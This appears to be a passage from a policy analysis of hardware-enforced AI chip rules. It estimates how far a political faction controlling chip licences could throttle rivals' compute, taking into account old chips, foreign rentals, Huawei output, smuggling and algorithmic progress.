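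### Unequal sides and larger stockpiles

A faction is unlikely to start level with its rivals. If it starts with k times their compute, every figure in the table for a perfect ban is multiplied by k. If the five largest owners were all on the rivals' side, the faction and its allies would have at most the remaining 29 per cent of compute, or 0.41 times as much as the rivals. After a year, throttling would only bring them level. They would have 2.8 times the rivals' compute after two years and 7.2 times after three. These estimates are generous to the faction, because the 29 per cent is a worldwide figure that includes Chinese and other foreign owners.

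With all five companies on its side, the faction would start with 2.4 times the compute of everyone else and have 6.4 times after one year of governed production. In these cases, which side the five companies take matters as much as one or two years of chip sales.

The rules would also cover a larger share of a fast-growing rival's compute than of the average owner's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If every chip sold from January 2025 had carried the rules, only about 22 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using by December would have predated them, plus any older chips it started using during the year. For the world as a whole, the share would have been about a third.

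Rivals could hoard ungoverned chips before the rules begin. Doubling their fleet this way would halve the faction's lead at every later date, provided nothing leaks. At G = 2.6, the faction would make up that loss in just under nine months. A million H100s would cost about $25 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price, not counting servers, buildings and electricity, though newer chips provide the same compute for less. A rival with that much money would gain time, but it would have to know the deadline in advance and find chips while everyone else was trying to buy them too.

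In the example, the rivals have only the old chips they started with, but other people own old chips too. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of what was running worldwide. A throttled developer could offer high prices to rent the rest. If it rented as many old chips from neutral owners as it already had, it would halve the faction's lead.

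Those owners might not agree. Most of this hardware belongs to the big cloud companies, which would depend on the signers for their own new chips. After two years at G = 2.6, about 85 per cent of a typical cloud company's fleet would be governed. Renting the other 15 per cent to the faction's main target would put the 85 per cent at risk, so the company might refuse, even though the rules could not stop its old chips from working. Rivals that own their hardware are much better protected against this pressure than rivals that rent.

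### How long old chips stay useful

The model values old and new H100-equivalents equally and assumes that chips last forever. Epoch AI has estimated how long chips remain useful for the largest training runs. It identified models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and measured the time from each chip design's release to the last such model trained on it. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onwards that were apparently no longer used for such models, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

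The study covers only five designs, and its method slightly overstates the time because companies publish models weeks or months after training them. Still, the result suggests that ageing would not ruin the model within its first three years. The study counts from a design's release, and some of the last ungoverned chips would be of a design only a few months old, so they could have three or more years left at the frontier. Developers in the study also gave up old chips when they could buy something better. A throttled rival could not buy better chips, so it would presumably keep its old ones for longer.

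Physical failure is a smaller problem than people often claim. Goedecke, a software engineer, traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect quoted on social media. His *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites contrary evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 per cent of the chips in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on a chip's position. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip.

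Goedecke admits that newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable. If half of the rivals' old chips failed within three years and could not be replaced, the faction's lead in the example would rise from 17.6 to about 35. With Titan's best failure rate, it would rise to about 18.5. The failure rate therefore has a large effect, but the choice between G = 1.5 and G = 2.6 has a larger one, changing the three-year lead by a factor of more than five.

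Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology lawyer at Princeton, expects owners to abandon old chips well before they fail. He notes in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the price of renting an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity earns more from newer chips because they do more work per watt.

His argument concerns owners who can buy the newer chips. A throttled rival would have spare electricity and a data centre full of disabled hardware, so it would benefit from running older chips even if they were inefficient. The market has also changed since he wrote. Epoch AI reported that rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about ten times a year, against 3.4 times for the capacity to produce it. Under those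 conditions, old chips would probably stay in use, though rivals who rent them would pay more.

Old chips fall behind fastest at inference. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Raw compute doesn't count memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running large models and have improved greatly in recent designs.

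If the model used annual growth of 4.6 times instead of 2.6, the ungoverned share of inference capacity would be 22 per cent after one year, 5 per cent after two and 1 per cent after three. But the 4.6 figure comes from a single year when a new generation of chips was spreading, so applying it over three years is a long extrapolation. With the 3.4 from Epoch AI's earlier calculation, which held the AI model and the type of request fixed, the shares would be 29, 9 and 3 per cent. On either figure, measuring compute in H100-equivalents overstates what rivals would have left for running agents.

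Nvidia claims a larger gap, saying its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its older H200. This is a manufacturer's best case for one model at one level of service, and it measures work per unit of electricity. A throttled rival with unused power connections would care more about work per chip, where the gap is smaller.

### Consumer chips and small clusters

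Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming graphics cards, millions of which are in homes and offices. Aarne and Petrie note that the best of these cards are not dramatically slower at AI work than data-centre chips and may be better value, but they expect an international agreement to exempt gaming cards. Large companies already avoid consumer cards for legal and practical reasons. The supply is probably too small for anyone to build a leading cluster, and an organisation that bought a large fraction of it would be easy to notice.

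Among a faction's rivals, this exemption would help small users most. A newspaper or an opposition party could run a modest model on a few gaming cards, and the signers would have no control over it. A laboratory that had just lost a million governed chips could not replace them with cards bought from shops. Aarne and Petrie mention a cheap way to narrow the exemption, through a tax or other incentive to sell consumer chips in a restricted form, much as games consoles make it hard to run arbitrary software. That would affect only new cards, and they regard recalling the existing ones as impractical.

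Old data-centre chips raise a different difficulty, because a government could limit how their owners use them without altering the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states agree on which clusters of ungoverned chips to ban, which to place under extra oversight and which to leave alone. They don't propose cluster sizes for these categories, but size affects how long a large training run would take. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would need more than nine months.

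A limit of 1,000 chips would therefore end training on that scale unless developers could split a run efficiently across many sites. It would have little effect on inference, because a rival with a million old chips could divide them into a thousand permitted clusters and serve as many users as before. Aarne and Petrie are uncertain how well training across separate data centres will work, but they think training very powerful models across home computers will probably never be feasible.

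They also want the limit to be adjustable, so that states can lower it if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and raise it if oversight works well. A faction could lower it for its own reasons, but inspectors would have to enforce the new limit at each site, so this would be slower and more public than refusing a licence.

### Counting and converting the old chips

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of the old stock, based on chipmakers' sales records and existing government registries. They expect to find nearly all of it easily, because the few companies that hold most of the chips already keep records for export control. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that the registered owner still had each chip and was not using it in a large undeclared cluster. Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration, since a registry is cheap to run and makes it easier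 to add further controls later.

They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips by checking satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigating possible front companies and noticing when AI researchers change their habits. Under a treaty between rival states, each government's agencies would watch the other state, but in a domestic scheme the agencies might answer to the faction, and they would be watching its rivals' engineers, among others. A firm with a secret stockpile would have to hide it from its own country's police and tax authorities as well as the chip inspectors.

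A census of old chips would not give the signers any control over them, but a faction could use it to find out which buildings to search, whose power to cut and which cloud companies to pressure. In the model, old chips are rivals' main protection in the first two years, but this assumes that the faction uses chip rules alone. If the faction had a list of addresses, rivals' remaining compute would be safe only to the extent that courts, police and cloud companies refused to help seize it.

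Aarne and Petrie suggest recalling some old chips to add the controls, which would go further than a census. If the recall converts a fraction r of the rivals' old chips, the 1 in the formula's denominator becomes 1 − r. Converting half of them would give the faction a lead of two to one on the first day. If one new chip in ten leaked, its lead would then be 3.9 after one year, 6.3 after two and 8.1 after three, compared with 2.2, 4.3 and 6.6 without the recall. If nothing leaked, converting half the chips would be worth nearly nine months of new production to the faction, the same as the rivals could gain by doubling their stockpile.

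A faction could also start the recall with its rivals' data centres. Recalls on that scale would be slow and disruptive, and the owners would have strong reason to fight them in court. The firmware conversion that Petrie and colleagues want to study would avoid the shipping and building work. But owners can skip firmware updates today, so to convert older chips this way, a government would first have to make refusal illegal or persuade manufacturers and cloud companies to withhold support from customers who refused.

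## Whether rivals could turn to compute abroad

Rivals who could no longer use their chips at home could look for compute in other countries, but much of it would not help them. Most chips in foreign data centres come from American designers, so signers in Washington might still control them. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, makes chips that no American signer controls, but an American company may not be free to use them. The number of chips a domestic rival could use is therefore much smaller than either the number abroad or the number without American rules.

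### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. Other countries received the remaining 18 per cent. If that share held at the end of 2025, when the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, they had about 3.6 million, roughly twice what OpenAI was using.

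A data centre abroad may still be within a faction's reach. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because cloud customers can work remotely. The five American companies that hold 71 per cent of AI compute also run data centres overseas, and American courts and agencies can give them orders about those sites.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports, from an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that most AI chips sold abroad are American designs made outside the United States. Foreign production makes it hard for American police to follow a shipment, but it would make little difference to chip rules, because the designer would include the security processor in the blueprint and the factory would build it into every unit. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would then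 need the same renewed permissions as one in Texas.

A faction's control might not extend to chips abroad for two reasons. First, a law might apply only to chips sold at home, and designers might then sell a rule-free version abroad. American politics is currently moving in the opposite direction, since the Chip Security Act covers exported chips but not domestic ones, and a scheme that grew out of it would reach foreign data centres first. Second, foreign governments might refuse to buy chips that Washington can switch off and insist on keys of their own. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough, a French licence would keep a chip in Paris running whatever the faction wanted, and a rival could use it if France and the chip's owner agreed.

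### Chips made outside the rules

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the supply of chips outside American control depends mostly on how many it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, and less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

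The main obstacle is memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory next to the processor, and export controls have cut Huawei off from the South Korean and American companies that make the best of it. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach about 11 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also expects Chinese production to stay small. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

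One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A rival that obtained the whole site would have about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could still train a large model there, since a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about five weeks on paper at 40 per cent of peak speed. However, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones mostly to run finished models.

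A foreign customer would also have to compete with Chinese customers. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them. But Beijing wants to export Chinese technology, and Huawei has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. On 30 November its cloud business began renting clusters of Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, two months after the service opened in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the clusters can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes.

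So a rival can now rent modest quantities of chips that American rules don't cover. Suppose Huawei let foreigners have a tenth of its 2026 output, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, and a group of American rivals outbid everyone else for all of it. If that group started with a million H100-equivalents and would normally buy 1.6 million more in a year, the Huawei chips would replace about 5 per cent of its purchases. The group would also take a legal risk, because the Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

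### Renting from home

Renting chips is much easier than buying or moving them, and Chinese companies have shown that it works. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rent. As of May 2026, US law barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not from renting them through the cloud. King thinks they were probably renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents, though the figure could be far higher because nobody outside the cloud companies keeps count.

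Using compute abroad is fairly simple in practice. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train models on rented Nvidia chips and take the results home. Moving the finished models is even easier, since a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit business connection.

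Contracts are more fragile. In the Malaysian case, according to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company had signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls on AI technology, the Malaysian data centre asked the client to register a local company instead, to avoid scrutiny. The arrangement survived because the client's government did not object, but an American laboratory hiding from an American faction would not have that protection at home.

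The faction could act against the laboratory without controlling the foreign chips. It could forbid the contract, tell banks to block the payments, or prosecute the executives who signed. A cloud company in another country could ignore these measures, but it would lose the laboratory as a customer because the laboratory could no longer pay. It would also have to consider the risk to its own chip supply, which usually comes from American designers.

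Washington has already begun to regulate this kind of renting, though so far it has aimed at foreign users. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill from June that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. In November the department announced a rule on remote access to advanced computing in overseas data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*. The rule is meant to stop restricted users from renting hardware they may not buy. An American company would not normally be a restricted user, so a faction would need a new rule or a new list to stop one from renting in Malaysia, though officials would already know how to enforce it.

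A January 2025 rule came closer to what a faction would want. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, explains that American companies seeking a general permit to build data centres in a large middle group of countries had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. The rule also put export controls on the weights of advanced models, unless the developer published them. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, but a later government could use similar limits to keep a rival's chips and models at home. If the exception for published weights remained, the rival could still lawfully get a model out, but only by making it available to everyone.

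Host governments would have mixed motives. CSIS reports that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts. A country that has invested so heavily would like more customers, and CSIS expected such countries to resent depending on Washington's goodwill and to drift slowly out of American control. But when the hard-drive story broke, Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. A government that checks on a customer to keep its access to Nvidia's chips would probably not risk that access for an American laboratory in trouble at home.

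China would be freer to host the faction's rivals, but a laboratory that moved its work to Chinese servers would give the faction a strong pretext for shutting it down. The laboratory's founders could instead emigrate, register a new company in, say, France, and hire whichever engineers were willing to move. The faction could then bar the company from selling its services in the United States, and the founders' former colleagues and customers at home would still have lost their compute.

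### Four rivals with different needs

A large AI company needs far more compute than the other organisations a faction might want to weaken. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents equalled nearly half of the compute that all countries outside the United States and China had received by the end of 2025. The company could not quickly move a large part of its work abroad, even if every host government agreed and every foreign customer gave up some capacity.

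Organisations that only run models need far less compute. The table below assumes a server with eight H100s can run a large open-weight model for about 100 people at once. The light-use column assumes a tenth of the staff are using the model at any moment, and the heavy-use column assumes every employee has an AI agent working all the time. The staff numbers are invented but realistic.

| Rival | H100s for light use | H100s for heavy use |
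|---|---|---|
| Opposition party with 300 staff | 8 | 24 |
| News organisation with 2,000 staff | 16 | 160 |
| State government with 100,000 staff | 800 | 8,000 |
| Large AI company | about 1.7 million | about 1.7 million |

The party needs tens of thousands of times less compute than the AI company, so the assumption about users per server could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction without changing the conclusion. The 2025 rule that CSIS analysed let organisations in the middle group of countries buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, so even officials who wanted tight controls treated that amount as small. Only the state government with heavy use would exceed it.

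The smaller rivals would face other difficulties. A news organisation with offices in several countries could rent a few servers through one of them within a day, and would mainly worry that the host government could read its reporters' notes. An opposition party would have to be careful about accepting discounted compute from a foreign provider, because American law bans foreign contributions to election campaigns and the discount could count as one. Even if the party paid full price, its opponents would attack it for keeping voter data on foreign servers.

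A state government would have the hardest time using compute abroad, because it is often barred from sending its tax and medical records out of the country and its rules make purchasing slow. But it has less reason to, since it could run old chips in its own buildings. Federal officials who wanted to seize those chips would have to confront another government with its own courts and police.

Fewer than 200 rented or second-hand chips would replace most of the compute that throttling took from the party or the news organisation. The state government would need between 800 and 8,000. All three would also need good enough models to run, and whether they had them would depend more on who publishes strong models than on where the chips are.

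### What smuggling shows

American export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, are the best test so far of how well a rich buyer can get chips that a government wants to deny it. Chinese buyers have still obtained large numbers of them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and, on Epoch AI's figures, about a third of China's. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one based on supply and one on the needs of Chinese models, put China's total higher, at around 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would make the smuggled share about a quarter.

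Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Both methods depend on guesses, most importantly about the share of smuggling that the authorities and reporters have noticed. Epoch AI's median guess is a quarter, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The final range is therefore 290,000 to 1.6 million.

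Trade statistics offer limited evidence of server smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Large-scale smuggling would produce such a gap, though it can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may explain part of the gap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found further signs of diversion in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low.

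These figures imply more smuggling than the Malaysian trade gap alone does. The 660,000 H100-equivalents would replace about 11 per cent of the 5.8 million that the rivals in the two-fleet example would normally buy over two years. China may have replaced a larger share of what it lost. If it would have owned a fifth of the world's AI compute without the controls, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It acquired about 1.2 million through legal purchases and domestic production, so smuggling would have made up nearly a quarter of the shortfall. The fifth is a guess, but if the true share were somewhat lower, smuggling would have made up even more of the shortfall.

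Chip rules would make smuggling much less useful. Export controls restrict where a chip can go, but a smuggled chip works like any other. A chip with an expiring licence would still need the signers to renew it after the chip was smuggled. A rival would have to smuggle chips that were never subject to the rules, or find a licence holder willing to secretly share their licences. Smuggling cases show that front companies can hide the real customer from a regulator, sometimes for years, and a rival could try the same deception with licences.

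Rivals could also tamper with the rules on their chips. A laboratory has skilled engineers and physical possession of its chips, and early security processors will probably have weaknesses. If someone found a flaw that worked on a whole generation of chips, the leak could grow suddenly from almost nothing to a large fraction of the rivals' fleet. The signers could then require an update that closed the flaw, and chips whose owners refused it would stop when their permissions ran out, unless the flaw also let them run without permissions. Nobody can quantify this risk before the hardware exists, and it is the main reason not to treat any estimate of the leak as a maximum.

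### Policing a data centre at home

Smugglers who supply China benefit from borders because American police have little power along most of the route. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Selling a smuggled chip is not illegal inside China, so reporters could call dealers and ask for prices. American officials also need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a suspicious building abroad.

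A domestic rival has to run its chips in its own country or sign contracts for foreign compute from there, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database, built from satellite images and public permits, that covers 86 sites and about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. China publishes little about its data centres at Horinger, but Epoch AI, a research institute with no legal powers, worked out when the buildings came into use, partly from the cooling fans on the roofs and the cars parked outside. A domestic agency could use the same methods and also ask for electricity bills and payroll records.

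Inspections would also be cheaper at home than abroad. Tavenner's interviewee and two colleagues assessed five ways to check where an exported chip is, including GPS and video calls. Only physical visits and timed signals from trusted servers met all their criteria, and the signals detected more missing chips per dollar in simulations of over ten million scenarios. A domestic inspector needs no visa or permission from a foreign ministry, and can return the next day with a warrant.

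A rival's lenders would probably demand their money back if they discovered an illegal cluster, and some employees might report it, out of principle or for a reward. A few hundred chips might stay hidden for a long time, but hiding a hundred thousand would take a supplier, a power station's worth of electricity, and a lot of luck.

### How much would escape

Whether rivals could rely on compute from abroad probably depends on their size, because foreign makers and smugglers can supply only a limited number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If domestic rivals, who face their own police and mostly governed chips, could obtain between a tenth and a quarter as much by deception, they would get 48,000 to 120,000 a year. They might get nothing from Huawei, or up to 88,000 if they received a tenth of its output.

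Rivals who would normally buy 1.6 million H100-equivalents in a year could then replace between 3 and 13 per cent of them with compute from abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from about 2.9 million and growing at the same rate, would normally buy about 4.6 million and could replace only 1 to 4.5 per cent. A newspaper could replace everything it lost, but it needs so little compute that it would barely affect the average.

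A reasonable range for the fraction of compute that escapes control is therefore 2 to 10 per cent, with 5 per cent as a central guess. This assumes that the law covers every significant American chip designer and that the same signers control exported chips. Smuggling to China tripled between 2024 and 2025, about as fast as the world's stock of chips, so the fraction may not shrink as the market grows. Huawei's contribution to it will probably shrink if the company's output falls towards 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

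If exported chips had no rules, or if foreign governments could license them independently, rivals could get much more compute abroad. King's likelier figure is that Chinese companies got about a quarter of the compute available to them by renting it abroad. American rivals with willing hosts might do as well, unless the faction stopped their contracts and payments. If they did as well, 20 to 30 per cent of their new compute could escape the faction's control, and the faction would never have more than about three to five times the compute of rivals who started level with it.

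## What rivals could still do with less compute

If rivals started with as much compute as the faction and could replace only a twentieth of the new chips they lost access to, they would have about a fifth of the faction's compute two years after the rules began. They could still get more out of the chips they kept, because methods for training and running AI improve every year. The faction's methods would improve too, so the rivals' position would depend on how fast each side improved and on what the rivals wanted AI to do.

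### From a compute ratio to a delay

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the operations, the developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Suppose a rival has R times less effective compute than the leader, and its effective compute multiplies by g each year. It reaches the leader's present level after

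t = ln R / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rival that is nine times behind and triples its effective compute every year needs two years, because 3 × 3 = 9.

With two equal fleets and no leaks, the faction's lead was 6.8 to one after two years. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the rivals gain no chips, they need about 1.7 years to reach the level the faction had at the two-year mark. If their chips also grew fivefold a year, their effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year and they would need eight or nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but rivals with restricted chip supplies could not keep up that pace. They could move chips from serving customers to training, which would raise their training compute once. If one new chip in twenty escaped the rules,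 the faction's lead after two years would be 5.2 to one and the rivals' fleet would grow about 1.4-fold in the third year. They would then need about 14 months to reach the faction's two-year level.

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found from data on 231 models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a similar rate from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

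Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year once all stages of training count, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its median is 16-fold, and its forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year if the training data and model size stay the same. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, since better data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms.

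The table shows how many months rivals with no new chips would need to reach the faction's present level. It covers three leads, taken from the two-fleet example at one, two and three years after the rules begin.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead of 2.6 (year 1) | Lead of 6.8 (year 2) | Lead of 17.6 (year 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 24 months | 49 months | 73 months |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 21 months | 31 months |
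| 10-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |

MIRI's estimate roughly measures the task of a rival with restricted compute, which would be to match a level that someone else has already reached. But it rests on few models, and Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to so few points sometimes gives absurd results. Tenfold is a reasonable central figure, and threefold is a cautious one.

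### Why the leader keeps moving

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) develops Aarne and Petrie's point that better efficiency helps large developers as well as small ones. It treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given performance costs less, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let a given budget buy better performance, which it calls the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to data.

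In their example, better methods bring a new capability within reach of a large developer first, then a medium-sized one and finally an individual, but by then the large developer has moved on to something better. The example assumes that everyone's budget stays constant. Throttling is harsher because only the faction's fleet keeps growing. Each further year of throttling therefore adds about five months to the delay if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and about ten months if it improves threefold. In the threefold case, a rival facing a 6.8-fold lead would need 21 months to reach the faction's present level, and by then the faction's effective compute would have grown another 36-fold. The faction's favoured laboratory might grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year.

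A 36-fold difference in effective compute does not make a model 36 times as useful. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models were four months and eight points behind the closed leaders on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. This suggests that the frontier was rising by about two points a month. At that pace, a ten-month delay equals a gap of about 20 points. That is the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 and its GPT-5 of August 2025, and most users would notice it immediately.

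Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model adds little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. A party that wants its meetings transcribed would soon reach such a ceiling and lose nothing by being a year behind. But a small lead may be worth a lot in contests, and Pilz and colleagues name trading, law and the competition for people's attention. A newspaper defending a libel suit might find its model adequate until the other side's lawyers used a better one.

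Rivals might learn of fewer improvements than the faction, since leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, which is less than about 1.5-fold a year, and larger runs explained much of the rest.

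But those experiments were millions of times smaller than a leading training run. A million H100s working together at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days and repeat the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, in about two weeks. A rival company with that many old chips could still train at today's frontier scale when the faction first throttled it. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would pass 10²⁸ operations in about two years, and the same million chips would then need more than nine months for one run. Universities and small firms would lose the gains from scale much sooner.

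### Whether better methods need compute themselves

The lag formula takes the improvement in methods as given. If researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, throttling would also slow the rivals' discoveries and make the rivals depend more on what others published.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations from the technical reports on two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All were used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett estimated from the original papers how many operations each innovation's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The Transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at peak speed could do that in about eleven hours.

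About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if every researcher had been limited to eight H100s. Limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have had much the same effect. Nine innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for splitting a large model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that American export controls probably do not slow it in rival states.

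Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent range 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s. That would be a very small burden for a company with a million old chips, but a noticeable one for a university department and for most of the start-ups that a throttled company might hope to learn from.

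Barnett's figures come from published successes. They leave out failed attempts, closed laboratories, everything after pretraining, and most of the later work of checking that an idea still holds in a large model. However, researchers short of compute would plan smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier, so a limit might hinder them less than you would expect from the catalogue.

Company spending suggests that the missing costs are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with far fewer chips than their American competitors, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. They would be unlikely to do so if eight H100s were enough. A likely explanation is that finding out which of a hundred ideas works at full size takes much more compute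 than coming up with them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between skilled labour and research compute, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If it is well above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips. If it is near 0, research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra compute add almost nothing.

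Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each firm's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the firms used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. A second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

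The two results imply very different outcomes for a throttled laboratory. Suppose compute and labour count equally in research, and throttling cuts the laboratory's research compute by a factor of 6.8. With an elasticity of 2.58, its effective research effort would fall by half, and it could make up the loss with 2.4 times as many researchers. With an elasticity of zero, its effective research effort would fall by 85 per cent, and hiring more researchers would not help.

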